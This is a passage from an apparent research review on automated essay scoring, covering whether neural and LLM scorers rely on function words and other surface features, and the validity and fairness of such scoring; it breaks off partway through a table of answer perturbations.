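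The number of function words and their share of the text can relate differently to the score. If a student writes a second page in the same style, the number doubles but the share stays the same. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) used several shares to predict human scores on Estonian school essays. Lexical density, the proportion of content words, was among the useful predictors of vocabulary and syntax scores. In the 12th-grade essays, a higher proportion of pronouns went with slightly lower vocabulary scores. Estonian uses case endings for much of what English expresses with prepositions, so these results are weak evidence about "to" and "of".

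The distinction may still help explain SkipFlow. Because it averages its states over the essay, it responds more directly to the share of function words than to their number. If weaker ASAP essays have a higher share of function words, SkipFlow could learn to penalise "the" and "to" even though longer essays contain more of both. Anyone with the ASAP essays could check whether weaker essays have a higher share by correlating each function word's share of the text with the human scores.

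### A shared topic

Students answering the same question use many of the same topic words, whether they write well or badly. Prompt 2 asks whether libraries should remove "books, music, movies, magazines, etc." from the shelves if people find them offensive, and includes a quotation about children and a book taken off the shelf. Every content word in the published lists for MANN and SkipFlow appears in the prompt, including "children", "shelves", "censorship" and "think".

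Words that appear in nearly every essay do little to separate strong essays from weak ones. If 95 per cent of strong essays and 90 per cent of weak ones contain "library", finding the word multiplies the odds that an essay is strong by only $0.95/0.90 \approx 1.06$. Practically every essay contains "to", so finding it multiplies the odds by about 1. If function words help a scorer at all, it must be because of how often or in what way students use them.

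The frequency and position of function words vary with sentence structure. "Because" usually introduces a reason, and "of" helps build longer noun phrases. For MANN, only frequency is likely to matter, since shuffling an essay's words barely changed its score. The shared-topic explanation therefore holds only if the frequency of "to" or "of" differs between high- and low-scoring essays on the same prompt. Neither function-word study reports such a difference.

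Bexte, Ding and Horbach (2025), in *Increasing the Generalizability of Similarity-Based Essay Scoring Through Cross-Prompt Training*, suggest nearly the opposite, that a scorer trained only on essays about a supposed face on Mars may treat "aliens" and "Mars" as important. They didn't check which words their scorers used, but their concern is reasonable, because a topic word can help predict the score if only the better-prepared students think of it or if weaker students repeat it constantly. The shared-topic explanation is strongest for words that the question gives to every student.

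Jeon and Strube provide some evidence that word frequencies do separate essays on the same prompt. They measured how far an essay's word frequencies differed from those of low-, middle- and high-scoring essays:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_{x} p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the frequency of word $x$ in one of the three groups and $q(x)$ is its frequency in the new essay. Adding the three results to their length-sensitive network raised QWK on ASAP from 0.766 to 0.772, and accuracy on the TOEFL essays from 64.0 to 66.9 per cent. They describe the measure as a way to consider content, but the formula covers all words and gives more weight to common ones, so some of the improvement could come from function words.

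### Few essays per prompt

A scorer for prompt 2 that is trained on the usual 60 per cent of essays learns from 1,080 essays, or about 378,000 words. If "to" makes up 3 per cent of the text, it appears more than 11,000 times in each pass through the essays, while a word that five students use once each appears only five times.

Rare words also give unreliable evidence. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The average score of five essays that contain a particular word then has a standard error of 0.36 points, compared with 0.036 points for 500 essays. If the word went with a score 0.2 points higher, the difference would be clear in 500 essays but indistinguishable from chance in five. A network that learns chance differences does worse on the separate essays used to choose its final version, so choosing the version that does best on those essays tends to discourage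 reliance on rare words.

The problem is worse in Taghipour and Ng's scorer, where the rarest words all share the "unknown" vector. Pretrained vectors should reduce the problem. In SkipFlow, for example, what the network learns about "censorship" may partly carry over to a rarer word with a similar GloVe vector, such as "suppression".

A shortage of data could explain why a student's unusual but well-chosen example adds nothing to the score. It can't explain why MANN gave little weight to "libraries" and "offensive", since those words must be common in essays on prompt 2. Researchers could test the effect of data size by training MANN on 250, 500 and 1,000 essays. If it matters, the share of attribution to function words should fall as the training set grows.

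### Scoring essays on a new question

Relying on topic words hurts a scorer when it grades essays on a prompt that was not in its training data. In *Prompt Agnostic Essay Scorer*, Ridley, He and colleagues (2020) trained scorers on seven of the ASAP prompts and tested them on the eighth, repeating this for each prompt. Dong and colleagues' 2017 network averaged a QWK of 0.435 in this test, compared with its published result of 0.764 when the training and test essays came from the same prompt.

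Ridley and colleagues attribute such failures to over-reliance on knowledge of particular prompts. To address this, they replaced each word with its part of speech. "I think computers are necessary" and "I believe censorship is useful" both become pronoun, verb, noun, verb, adjective, so the network receives the same input for both. This keeps more information about function words than about content words. By default, NLTK, the toolkit they used, gives "to" its own tag but gives "computers" the same tag as every other plural common noun.

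They tried the replacement on Dong's network and on a simpler one made of convolutional layers, which combine small groups of neighbouring words.

| Network | Input | QWK, prompt 2 | QWK, prompt 7 | Average QWK, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Words | 0.500 | 0.236 | 0.286 |
| Convolutional | Part-of-speech tags | 0.280 | 0.575 | 0.399 |
| Dong and colleagues | Words | 0.467 | 0.336 | 0.435 |
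| Dong and colleagues | Part-of-speech tags | 0.324 | 0.520 | 0.490 |

Tags improved the average for both networks but made both worse on prompt 2, the prompt that the function-word lists come from. Prompt 1 also asks for a persuasive letter to a newspaper, so the vocabulary of argument may have carried over to prompt 2. Ridley and colleagues' complete scorer combined tags with general features such as length, readability and the proportion of stopwords, and reached 0.686. A simple model that used only the general features reached 0.641.

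In this setting, topic words are the shortcut, even under the strict definition of Tanaka and colleagues. The word "aliens" might help predict scores for essays about Mars but not for essays about libraries. A pattern of function words that still predicts scores on a new question would not be a shortcut under that definition, although it might be irrelevant to what the essays are meant to measure.

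Bexte and colleagues discouraged the use of topic words in another way. Their scorer compares two essays and predicts the difference between their scores, and they trained it only on pairs from different prompts. In the best case, QWK on unseen prompts rose from 0.26 to 0.55. They kept the amount of training data constant as they added prompts, so the benefit of extra prompts came from variety, not additional essays.

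*Towards Prompt Generalization* (Do, Park and colleagues, 2025) still uses part-of-speech tags, giving its scorer those of both the original essay and an automatically corrected copy. Adding the corrected copy raised average QWK for conventions, such as spelling and punctuation, from 0.437 to 0.451, but QWK for the overall score stayed at about 0.67. Conventions should depend less on topic than any other trait scored, yet they had the lowest QWK, so removing topic words doesn't make a scorer good at judging grammar.

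Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Topic-aware Prompt-tuning for Cross-topic Automated Essay Scoring*, object that scorers built on features common to all topics can't properly judge whether an essay addresses its own topic. In their tests of pretrained models that read the actual words, BERT with all its weights adjusted averaged 0.481 across the scored qualities. A method that freezes the pretrained model and trains only a small set of added vectors averaged 0.542, about the same as the 0.536 that Do and colleagues list for the tag-based scorer of Ridley and colleagues. Replacing words with tags may therefore be unnecessary if training leaves the pretrained model mostly intact. Li and Ng (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Automated Essay Scoring of Multiple Traits*, note that researchers have done little to analyze why the best scorers for unseen prompts work.

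These results don't explain why MANN relies on function words, because training and testing a scorer on one prompt doesn't penalize it for using topic words. If anything, Dong's network did so much worse on new prompts that ordinary scorers seem to learn a lot that is specific to one prompt. Topic words may explain only part of that drop, since tags recovered just 0.055 of the 0.329 that the network lost, and the prompts also differ in genre, essay length and score scale. Researchers could train MANN on prompt 2 and test it on prompt 1, another persuasive task with essays of similar length. If MANN relies mainly on "to" and "of", it should lose much less accuracy than a scorer that relies on words about libraries.

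## Are function words irrelevant to writing ability?

A habit of wording could predict scores on every question without reflecting how well someone writes. Parekh and colleagues thought this was true of function words, and in 2020 they called "is", "was", "I" and "my" "construct-irrelevant". A year later Singla and colleagues rewrote the passage to contrast "function words" with "content words", describing the same pattern without calling the function words irrelevant. The newer wording is better because a function word's relevance depends on what the test measures, and on whether the scorer responds to how the student uses the word or only to its presence.

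Parekh and colleagues present an essay about censorship in libraries that scored 3 out of 6 and contains "this is a on going debate" and "there are to many people". A rater could fairly count both mistakes against the student's command of written English, so function words do provide evidence of ability. But "to" is also at the top of MANN's positive list, and a scorer that credits "to" wherever it appears would reward this student for misspelling "too".

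### What learners get wrong

Function words are most clearly relevant to writing ability in people learning English. Russian, for example, has no articles, so its speakers have to learn when English needs one. The choice of preposition is often idiomatic, as in "good at" and "interested in". Auxiliary verbs show tense and agreement, and pronouns and conjunctions connect one statement to the next.

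*The CoNLL-2013 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, which describes a contest for programs that correct learners' writing, notes that much research in the field covers article and preposition errors because learners make them so often. A similar contest in 2012 covered only these two types. *Contrastive Analysis with Predictive Power* (2016) reports error counts for the FCE corpus, a collection of learners' exam scripts. Missing determiners (articles and words like "this") were the third most common error related to language structure, with 2,967 cases. Unnecessary determiners were seventh, with 1,321.

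These errors also become rarer as learners improve. *Classifying Syntactic Errors in Learner Language* (2020) measured this with corrected essays from the dataset that Bryant, Felice and colleagues released for *The BEA-2019 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*. The table shows the percentage of words in each class that became a different part of speech in the corrected version.

| Word class | Level A (lowest) | Level B | Level C | Native speakers |
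|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinating conjunctions | 19.6 | 13.6 | 7.7 | 5.8 |
| Determiners | 14.3 | 9.3 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Prepositions | 10.9 | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Auxiliary verbs | 9.9 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Pronouns | 9.2 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Adjectives | 12.5 | 7.7 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| Nouns | 6.6 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Main verbs | 5.5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

At the lowest level, this happened to one determiner in seven, compared with one noun in fifteen. Function words probably cause more trouble than these figures show, because replacing "in" with "on" doesn't change the part of speech. But function words aren't unique. Beginners have more trouble with adjectives than with prepositions, and the error rates for nouns and determiners fall about equally steeply from level A to level C.

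The last column is the most relevant to ASAP because its essays come from American schools, where most students are presumably native speakers. If native speakers rarely make these mistakes, the mistakes can't help much in telling a good essay from a mediocre one. But students in grades 7 to 10 may make more of them than the native speakers in this dataset, as the mistake "to many people" suggests.

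### Counting words and using them correctly

All of this supports a scorer that detects errors. A scorer that responds to how often "the" appears is doing something else. Suppose an essay needs $N$ determiners, and the student leaves out $M$ of them and adds $U$ unnecessary ones. Ignoring wrong choices such as "a" for "the", the number of determiners in the essay and the number of errors are

$$C = N - M + U, \qquad E = M + U$$

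A student who leaves out five determiners and adds five unnecessary ones uses as many determiners as a student who makes no mistakes. In the FCE corpus, the 4,288 errors of these two kinds change the total number of determiners by only 1,646, because the two kinds partly cancel out. $N$ also varies with the length of the essay and what the student chooses to say. MANN's scores barely changed when the researchers shuffled an essay's words, so MANN is probably much closer to measuring $C$ than $E$.

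Even so, $C$ could be informative. The best evidence comes from Pennebaker and colleagues, who studied the admissions essays of 25,975 students who entered a large American state university between 2004 and 2007. Each student wrote two essays, averaging 558 words. The researchers calculated what percentage of each student's words belonged to each of eight classes of function word, then compared these percentages with the student's grades over up to four years of college.

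The table gives the average correlation with grades. It also shows which words from each class are on the 2021 lists of positive and negative attributions for MANN and SkipFlow.

| Word class | Correlation with grades | MANN | SkipFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | +0.12 | negative: a | negative: the, a |
| Prepositions | +0.04 | positive: to, of; negative: by | positive: of; negative: to, in |
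| Negations | −0.02 | none | none |
| Conjunctions | −0.06 | none | negative: or |
| Adverbs | −0.09 | none | none |
| Personal pronouns | −0.10 | positive: we; negative: I | positive: our; negative: I |
| Impersonal pronouns | −0.15 | none | negative: that |
| Auxiliary verbs | −0.21 | positive: are, do | positive: is; negative: do, be |

Pennebaker and colleagues combined the eight percentages into a single index by adding those for articles and prepositions, subtracting the other six, and adding 30 to keep the result positive. Essays with a high index tended to describe objects, goals and plans formally, while those with a low index tended to tell personal stories. The correlation between the index and grades was between 0.18 and 0.20 in each of the four years.

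A correlation of 0.20 corresponds to 4 per cent of the variation in grades, some of which test scores and high-school rank already explain. Those two measures explained 21.9 per cent of the variation in first-year grades, and adding the index raised this to 23.0 per cent. Using the eight classes separately added about 2 percentage points. The published correlations also imply that, among students with the same admission-test score, the correlation between the index and grades would fall from 0.20 to about 0.11.

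This effect is real and comes from a very large sample, but it is a poor defence of the essay scorers. The outcome was college grades, so the study doesn't show that raters preferred essays with more articles. The scorers' word lists don't match the pattern either. Only nine of the 20 table entries for MANN and SkipFlow have the same sign as the correlation for their word class, about what chance would produce. Both scorers have "a" on their negative lists, although articles had the clearest positive link with grades.

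Evidence about human essay scores is more limited. Most reported correlations are for counts of function words, so essay length could explain them. The study by Karjus and colleagues used proportions, but it looked at Estonian essays.

### Why a grammar word may deserve no credit

Most criteria in a rubric for argumentative writing have little to do with grammar. An essay could use every article correctly and still lack the clear position, supporting reasons and organisation described in the GRE rubric.

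A student can also change their wording habits without writing any better. Pennebaker and colleagues showed that function words predict grades, but when they ask whether admissions offices should use word counts to select students, they answer "Probably not". They expect that students would soon take courses in function words to beat the system. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani list "shell language", phrases that introduce or organise claims without adding anything to them, among the strategies that test-takers already use against automated scorers. In the invented example "it is important to note that the", five of seven words are function words.

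In *Technology-Based Assessment*, Bennett, LaMar and Mazzeo (2025) ask testing programmes to consider how automated scoring affects the way students write and teachers teach. Their example is a student who uses rare words and complex sentences everywhere, believing that the scorer rewards them. If students learned that a scorer rewarded "of", some would presumably write "the opinion of the author of the book" instead of "the author's opinion".

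A third objection is that credit for common words makes poor feedback. A student can do very little with being told that her essay used "of" too few times. This objection doesn't apply to feedback on errors. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani quote the feedback that Ellis Page imagined in 1966, which included an instruction to check subject–verb agreement in the second paragraph, a problem the student can find and correct. It is less clear whether such feedback improves writing, since the research they review is inconclusive, and they suggest that what works for native speakers may not work for learners.

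The second and third objections are objections to counting. They don't show that correct grammar is irrelevant to writing, and they mostly wouldn't apply to a scorer that could tell "a on going debate" from "an ongoing debate".

### A proficiency essay and a reading answer

In some tests, however, even correct use of function words should earn nothing. The usual American reference on this is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publishes it jointly with the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The book's chapter on validity lists things that might affect scores on a reading-comprehension test without being part of reading comprehension, including "the writing skill needed to compose a response". On this view, a student who understood the passage about airships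 shouldn't lose credit for writing "wind was too strong for airship".

Function words can still matter to such an answer, because some of them change what it says. Take these two invented answers:

> The airships could not land because the wind was strong.

> The wind was strong because the airships could not land.

The first answer gives a sensible reason and the second is nonsense, but they contain exactly the same words. "Because" is evidence of understanding only when the right cause follows it. Deleting "not" from the first answer reverses part of its meaning, yet many programs discard "not" as a stopword.

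The table compares an essay that tests proficiency in English with an ASAP reading-comprehension answer.

| Word class | Legitimate evidence in a proficiency essay | Legitimate evidence in a reading answer | Illegitimate route to a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | The student knows when a noun needs "a", "the" or neither | Almost none, unless the meaning becomes unclear | Credit for every "the", needed or not |
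| Prepositions | Idiomatic choices, as in "interested in" | A correct relation from the passage, such as "above the city" | Padding noun phrases with "of" |
| Auxiliary verbs | Correct tense and agreement | Whether something happened, could happen or should have happened | Credit for "is" and "was" in any sentence |
| Pronouns | Clear reference and correct form | The right person or thing from the passage | A fixed penalty for "I", even where the question invites an opinion |
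| Conjunctions | Control of complex sentences | A correct link between cause and effect | "Because" followed by something that isn't a reason |
| Negation | Correct form, as in "did not go" | Whether the claim is true of the passage | Credit for "not" without regard to what it denies |

The "construct-irrelevant" label would be easier to defend for ASAP's four reading prompts than for the library essay, but the published word lists for MANN and SkipFlow cover only the library essay.

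The TOEFL provides some evidence that the same scoring features may work less well for a source-based answer than for an opinion essay. Its independent task asks for an opinion, while its integrated task asks students to write about material they have just read and heard. In *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023) cite a study of e-rater, a feature-based scorer from the testing organisation ETS. The study compared how e-rater's scores and human ratings correlated with students' results on the reading, listening and speaking sections. The correlations were similar for the independent task, but for the integrated task e-rater's were uniformly lower than those for human ratings. Barkaoui and Woodworth also analysed 192 essays by 48 learners and found that the relationship between e-rater's scores and human ratings of some writing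 features varied significantly with the type of task. None of this work isolates function words, and 48 learners is a small sample.

### What a validity argument has to show

According to Bennett and colleagues, the most common way to evaluate an automated scorer is to check whether it agrees with human raters at least as well as the raters agree with one another. MANN looks good by that standard, but they regard agreement as only one piece of evidence. The *Standards* similarly call, in the *Validity* chapter, for evidence that supports a particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. Strong evidence for one part of an interpretation doesn't reduce the need for evidence about the other parts.

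In *Validity Argument in Language Testing*, Chapelle and Voss describe argument-based validation as a way to plan the research that an interpretation of scores needs. The researcher states each step between a student's performance and the use of the score, then looks for evidence for and against it. The step at issue here is the explanation inference, which Barkaoui and Woodworth define as the claim that differences between automated scores come from differences in writing ability, as the test's developers define that ability.

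Agreement can't establish this claim, because a scorer and a rater can arrive at the same number for different reasons. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite one study in which e-rater's scores correlated 0.97 with human ratings, and another in which content accounted for only 1 to 6 per cent of the variance in scores from Criterion, a system based on e-rater. (The two results come from different studies, so they may not describe the same version of the scorer.)

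Hemenway and Wolfe report a similar contrast for their DeBERTa scorers, which agreed well with raters (QWKs of roughly 0.78 to 0.89). When they compared the most important features with the rubrics, features that matched the rubric for expression made up 90 to 95 per cent of the total importance. For conventions, which covers grammar, the share was only 12 to 18 per cent. But their measures of grammar were crude. The count of grammar issues, for example, covered only selected patterns of subject–verb agreement, so the scorers may have responded to errors that the features missed.

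Barkaoui and Woodworth take two requirements for the explanation inference from Ben-Simon and Bennett. The scorer's features must cover the aspects of writing that experts consider important, and each automated feature must relate sensibly to human ratings of the same feature. For MANN, meeting the first requirement would mean showing that the scorer responds to, for example, the quality of an argument about censorship. The second is harder to apply because MANN has no named features. A researcher could ask raters to judge grammar separately and check whether the total attribution of "to", "of" and similar words rises with those ratings among essays of equal length. If it didn't, the claim that these words serve as evidence of grammatical skill would be hard to defend.

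The human scores need justification too. Bennett and colleagues ask whether raters use shortcuts, such as judging an answer by its length. If the ASAP raters did, MANN could have learned the same shortcuts from them, and some of its agreement with them would reflect shared mistakes. Bennett and colleagues also suggest comparing a scorer with the average rating of several experts working under good conditions, instead of a single rushed rating.

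Some researchers doubt that current scorers can meet a strict standard of relevance. *Validity Arguments for AI-Based Automated Scores*, a 2022 journal article, argues that many scoring engines can't be highly accurate without some features that are hard to explain and not obviously relevant to the construct. That may well be true, but improving accuracy doesn't make those features relevant. Using them is a trade-off that has to be justified for each test, and the justification must be stronger when more depends on the score. Bennett and colleagues add that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to evaluate automated scores rigorously without knowing how the program produces them.

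The current edition of the *Standards* dates from 2014, before any of the scorers in the function-word studies existed. A new edition is in preparation, and respondents to a survey by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues, *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, asked for it to cover AI and automation. The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes an April session on the foundations of the revised text, one of three sessions at which AERA and NCME planned to collect members' comments.

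### First language, dialect and family background

If groups of students use function words differently, a scorer that relies on these words may treat the groups differently. First language clearly affects the errors learners make. *Contrastive Analysis with Predictive Power* compared writers with different native languages on the 20 most common structural errors in the FCE corpus. Each type's share of a writer's total errors differed by native language for 16 of the 20 types at the 1 per cent significance level, and 13 of them, including missing determiners, also differed at the 0.1 per cent level. The shares of unnecessary determiners and unnecessary prepositions did not differ significantly.

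A scorer that takes off points for missing articles would therefore probably affect speakers of some languages more than others. This isn't necessarily unfair in a test of English proficiency, since using articles correctly is part of the skill. But in a reading test, it could lower the score of a student who understood the passage. The *Validity* chapter gives an example from employment testing, where vocabulary more complex than the job requires may put English learners at a disadvantage.

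Dialect could cause the same problem for native speakers. In African American English, "they working" can be grammatical without "are", one of the words that MANN credits. Neither function-word preprint reports scores by dialect or first language, so this risk is inferred from the word lists rather than measured.

The evidence about family background is better. In Pennebaker and colleagues' data, students whose parents had more education tended to have a higher function-word index. The correlation was 0.22, slightly stronger than the index's correlation with college grades. *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income* reached a similar conclusion from 60,000 undergraduate applications, using style measures that include the frequency of articles, prepositions and pronouns. A scorer that rewarded the formal style that scores high on the index would tend to favour students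 from better-educated families. Some of that advantage may reflect better writing, since these students may also have had more practice and better teaching, but the correlations don't measure how much.

Bennett and colleagues ask whether a scorer works equally well across population groups and whether the raters do too, which is easy to overlook. Suppose raters of the airship answers take off half a point for missing articles, although the rubric covers only comprehension, and a scorer learns to do the same. Among students with equal human scores, the automated scores would show no difference between language groups, so the scorer would look fair. Comparing both sets of scores with an outside measure of comprehension, such as multiple-choice questions on the same passage, could reveal the problem.

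## Do newer transformer and language-model scorers rely on surface features?

No published study appears to compare the weight of function words and content words in any scorer newer than Singla and colleagues' BERT model. So nobody has shown whether newer scorers credit "to" and "of" as Parekh and colleagues reported for MANN. The nearest evidence is about other surface features, such as length, repeated words, spelling and sentence complexity, but a scorer could rely heavily on any of these without rewarding function words.

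Some newer scorers are transformers fine-tuned on scored essays. Others are general-purpose language models that score from an instruction, often without any example essays. The likely causes of MANN's habit, such as the link between length and score in the ASAP essays, apply to a scorer that learns from such essays. A language model that scores from an instruction would have to pick up a similar habit from its general training. (ASAP is public, so that training may have included some of its essays and scores.)

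### Transformers trained on scored essays

Fiacco, Adamson and Rosé (2023), in *Towards Extracting and Understanding the Implicit Rubrics*, studied four scorers built on Longformer, a transformer for long texts. The scorers rated organisation, main idea, support and language. Longer essays tended to score higher in the original data, so the researchers chose training essays with a more even mix of lengths at each score level. On new writing prompts, the predicted scores still correlated with word count, from 0.44 for language to 0.55 for support, so word count alone could predict about 19 to 30 per cent of the variation in the scores. The researchers considered this correlation acceptably low. Some of it is probably legitimate, since supporting a claim takes space.

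They also recorded the activity of each network's units on each essay, grouped units whose activity varied together, and checked which essay features each group correlated with. All four scorers had groups that correlated with basic statistics such as the numbers of words, sentences and paragraphs, and the number of paragraphs probably mattered most. But the scorers had learned more than counting. For organisation, 41 per cent of the matching feature groups described how the essay's statements related to one another, for example as contrast or evidence.

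Fiacco and colleagues counted any correlation above 0.2 as a match, which is a low bar. A correlation also doesn't show that changing only the number of paragraphs would change the score. Their word features included lists of transition words and informal words, but no general category for function words.

Hemenway and Wolfe imitated their DeBERTa scorers for expression and conventions with random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. Each forest used 61 human-readable features and was trained on 80 per cent of the responses. On the rest, it explained between 81 and 95 per cent of the variance in DeBERTa's scores, depending on the writing prompt and whether the score was for expression or conventions. Three simpler ways of combining the features explained between 26 and 86 per cent.

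Features that people can name are thus enough to predict most of what these scorers do. DeBERTa may not use those features itself, because the forest would predict its scores equally well if it used others that were closely correlated with them.

The most important feature in all six imitations was "cohesion strength", which combines the word overlap between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. "Response completeness", a sentence count capped at five, was also consistently near the top, so both features partly measure length. The features closest to function words were pronoun use and causal and temporal connectives, such as "because". Hemenway and Wolfe don't mention either among the leading features, and they give no ranks for them or for overall length.

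Function words may still contribute to the top feature. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of different words in two neighbouring sentences, with each word reduced to its dictionary form, their overlap is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Take these two invented sentences:

> Censorship hurts the readers of a library. The parents of a child can choose a book.

They have 12 different words between them and share "the", "of" and "a", so the overlap is 3/12, or 0.25, even though they share no content words. Hemenway and Wolfe apparently counted all words when calculating overlap. Splitting the feature into one overlap for function words and another for content words, then refitting the forest, would show which predicts DeBERTa's scores. This would need no new essays or human scores.

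There are reasons besides crude measures of grammar to be cautious about the poor match between the leading features and the conventions rubric. One researcher decided which features matched which parts of the rubric, and nobody independently checked those decisions. Several of the combined features were also designed with the rubrics in mind, which probably contributed to the much higher figure for expression.

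Even with those measures, the forest predicted most of the variance in the conventions scores. DeBERTa may be using general signs of a good response to score conventions. Alternatively, students who write longer and better-connected responses may also make fewer mistakes, so the forest could predict the effect of mistakes its features don't detect. Adding errors to a response without changing its length or number of sentences would help separate these explanations.

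### Language models compared with human markers

Several studies from 2026 compare the features that language models and people give weight to. The most detailed is by Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*. They had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark psychology assignments from three British universities, without showing the models example assignments. They measured 33 features of 608 assignments and reduced these features to six components, each a weighted mixture of related ones. The table shows the change in marks, out of 100, associated with a one-unit increase in each component. The components have different spreads, so the numbers can be compared across a row but not down a column.

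| Component | Human marks | Average of the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Length and information density | +0.98 | +0.84 |
| Rich and varied vocabulary | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Sentence complexity and readability | +0.01 | +0.34 |
| Lexical density versus cohesion | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| Conversational versus formal style | −0.52 | +0.14 |
| Informal style | +0.14 | −0.11 |

Only the first two components reliably predicted the human marks. The first three reliably predicted the models' marks.

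The fourth row is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing function words with content words, because lexical density usually means the proportion of content words. The component predicted neither set of marks, which is mild evidence that current language models don't favour essays with an unusually high or low share of function words. The evidence is only mild because the component also includes cohesion, and the two could have opposite effects. A model could also reward some function words and penalise others, as SkipFlow appears to do, which would leave the total share unrelated to the mark.

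The six components and the university together explained 38.5 per cent of the variation in the models' average marks but only 11.1 per cent in human marks. Averaging three models' marks evens out some of the differences between them, which makes the average easier to predict, but the figure for single models was still 32 to 36.5 per cent. Part of the remaining gap may come from noise in the human marks, since each assignment had only one human mark, and part from markers' judgements of content that the 33 features don't capture.

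Corsi and colleagues emphasise sentence complexity, which predicted the models' marks but not the human ones. However, the estimate for the human marks has a standard error of 0.17, so its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.32 to +0.34 and just reaches the models' value. The human markers may therefore have given sentence complexity some credit that the study was too small to detect.

The similar figures for length are also a little misleading. At each university, the models' marks were less spread out than the human marks, with standard deviations 46 to 83 per cent as large, so gaining the same number of marks moves an assignment further up a model's ranking than a human marker's.

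The results also varied by university. The models' average marks correlated more strongly than human marks with 29 of the 33 features at Manchester Metropolitan and 27 at Cambridge, but with only 14 at Nottingham. None of the models received the full marking rubric in the main comparison, because it hadn't made any of them more accurate in earlier trials. A model with little guidance on what to reward may rely on general signs of good prose, though the study doesn't test whether a rubric changes the feature weights.

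A conference abstract, *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* (2026), reports a similar difference for Qwen, a Chinese language model, on 505 English essays by Chinese high-school students. Qwen gave more weight than the human raters to accurate grammar, sophisticated vocabulary and complex syntax, especially in high-scoring essays. The raters tolerated minor errors and put more emphasis on content and visual presentation. In Qwen's scores, complex vocabulary could also make up for errors in grammar and spelling. The abstract gives no figures for the size of these differences.

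Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found the same strictness about errors in GPT and Llama models, including GPT-5 mini. They tested the models on essays from two ASAP writing prompts and a set of essays by undergraduates learning English. On the ASAP essays, no model given the basic instruction reached a QWK above 0.30 with either human rater, while the two raters reached 0.72 with each other. When the researchers read essays on which the models and raters disagreed widely, they found that the models often took off points for minor mistakes the raters had overlooked. A grammar checker found at least one error in every essay that the human raters had given the top score.

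Mathew and colleagues also concluded that the models overrate short, underdeveloped essays. If so, the models give less weight to length than human raters do, though automated scorers are usually criticised for giving it too much. But the models also rarely gave scores near either end of the scale. A model that gives nearly every essay a middling score will overrate weak essays, which are mostly short, and underrate strong ones, which are mostly long, regardless of which features it uses. A better test would check whether, among essays with the same human score, the models give higher scores to the shorter ones.

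The evidence about errors is more convincing because it also fits Wang and colleagues' experiment, in which deliberate misspellings lowered the scores that language models gave. It is reasonable for scorers to respond to errors in a writing test, but the models seem to give errors more weight than trained raters think they deserve.

### Changing a model's internal state

Comparisons of feature weights can't show what causes a score. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) tested for causes by changing the internal state of 25 language models while they scored 75 responses to BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of English for college students. BESTEP raters use separate criteria such as grammar, vocabulary, cohesion, and spelling and punctuation.

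The researchers took 26 high-scoring responses and had another language model damage each one on a single criterion at a time. Two trained raters identified the damaged criterion correctly in all 104 cases. The researchers then recorded each scorer's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the point where it was about to give a score. For each criterion, the difference between the average states gives a direction:

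$$d_{\text{grammar}} = \bar{h}_{\text{original}} - \bar{h}_{\text{grammar damaged}}$$

Adding a multiple of $d_{\text{grammar}}$ to the state should make a response look more grammatical to the model. The researchers measured how this changed the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each.

The models seem to combine different kinds of language quality into one general signal, even though their internal states partly distinguish the criteria in longer responses. If they judged each criterion separately, the grammar direction should help a response with damaged grammar much more than the vocabulary direction does. The matching direction raised scores by only 0.0074 points more than a mismatched one, or 1.74 per cent of the effect. Among the quarter of directions measured most reliably, the advantage was still only 8.3 per cent.

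The spelling and punctuation direction raised scores most overall. It also raised the scores of responses with damaged vocabulary more than the vocabulary direction did. The direction for relevance of argument had no detectable effect. Huang and colleagues also derived a direction from the overall human scores, which raised the models' scores less than the criterion directions did on average. They suggest that the models may rely more on surface language than on the information about quality in their internal states.

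That suggestion needs caution because BESTEP scores spelling and punctuation only in its shortest task, where responses average about 47 words. The strongest direction therefore comes from only five pairs of responses. The spelling and grammar directions were also nearly identical in that task. The raters confirmed which criterion the damage affected, but this doesn't show that everything else stayed the same.

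The models were also fairly poor scorers, with a median correlation of only 0.41 between their scores and the human scores. They were base models, trained to continue text but not to follow instructions, and the largest had about 10 billion parameters. The seven models with correlations of at least 0.6 showed the same lack of separation between criteria, so poor scoring probably isn't the whole explanation. Human raters may also let their overall impression affect their scores on separate criteria. The 75 responses had only overall human scores, so the study can't show whether the models do this more than people.

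The grammar direction is the most relevant to function words, but it mixes them with other grammatical features. In one published example, the damaged version drops one "is" and changes another to "are", but it also has wrong verb endings and word order. Researchers could apply the same method to pairs of responses that differ only in their articles or prepositions. They would then need to check whether the resulting direction raises the score of any response, including one whose function words are already correct.

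### A language model combined with a regression

Walsh and Ivan built a scorer for answers about workplace and personal dilemmas. It uses a language model to check whether an answer shows particular behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict. A regression trained on human ratings then converts the results of these checks into a score from 1 to 5. Padding or bad spelling can presumably affect the score only by changing those results.

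They altered 545 answers in various ways and scored them again. In the table, the effect size is roughly the change in standard deviations.

| Change to the answer | Average words | Average score | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 | |
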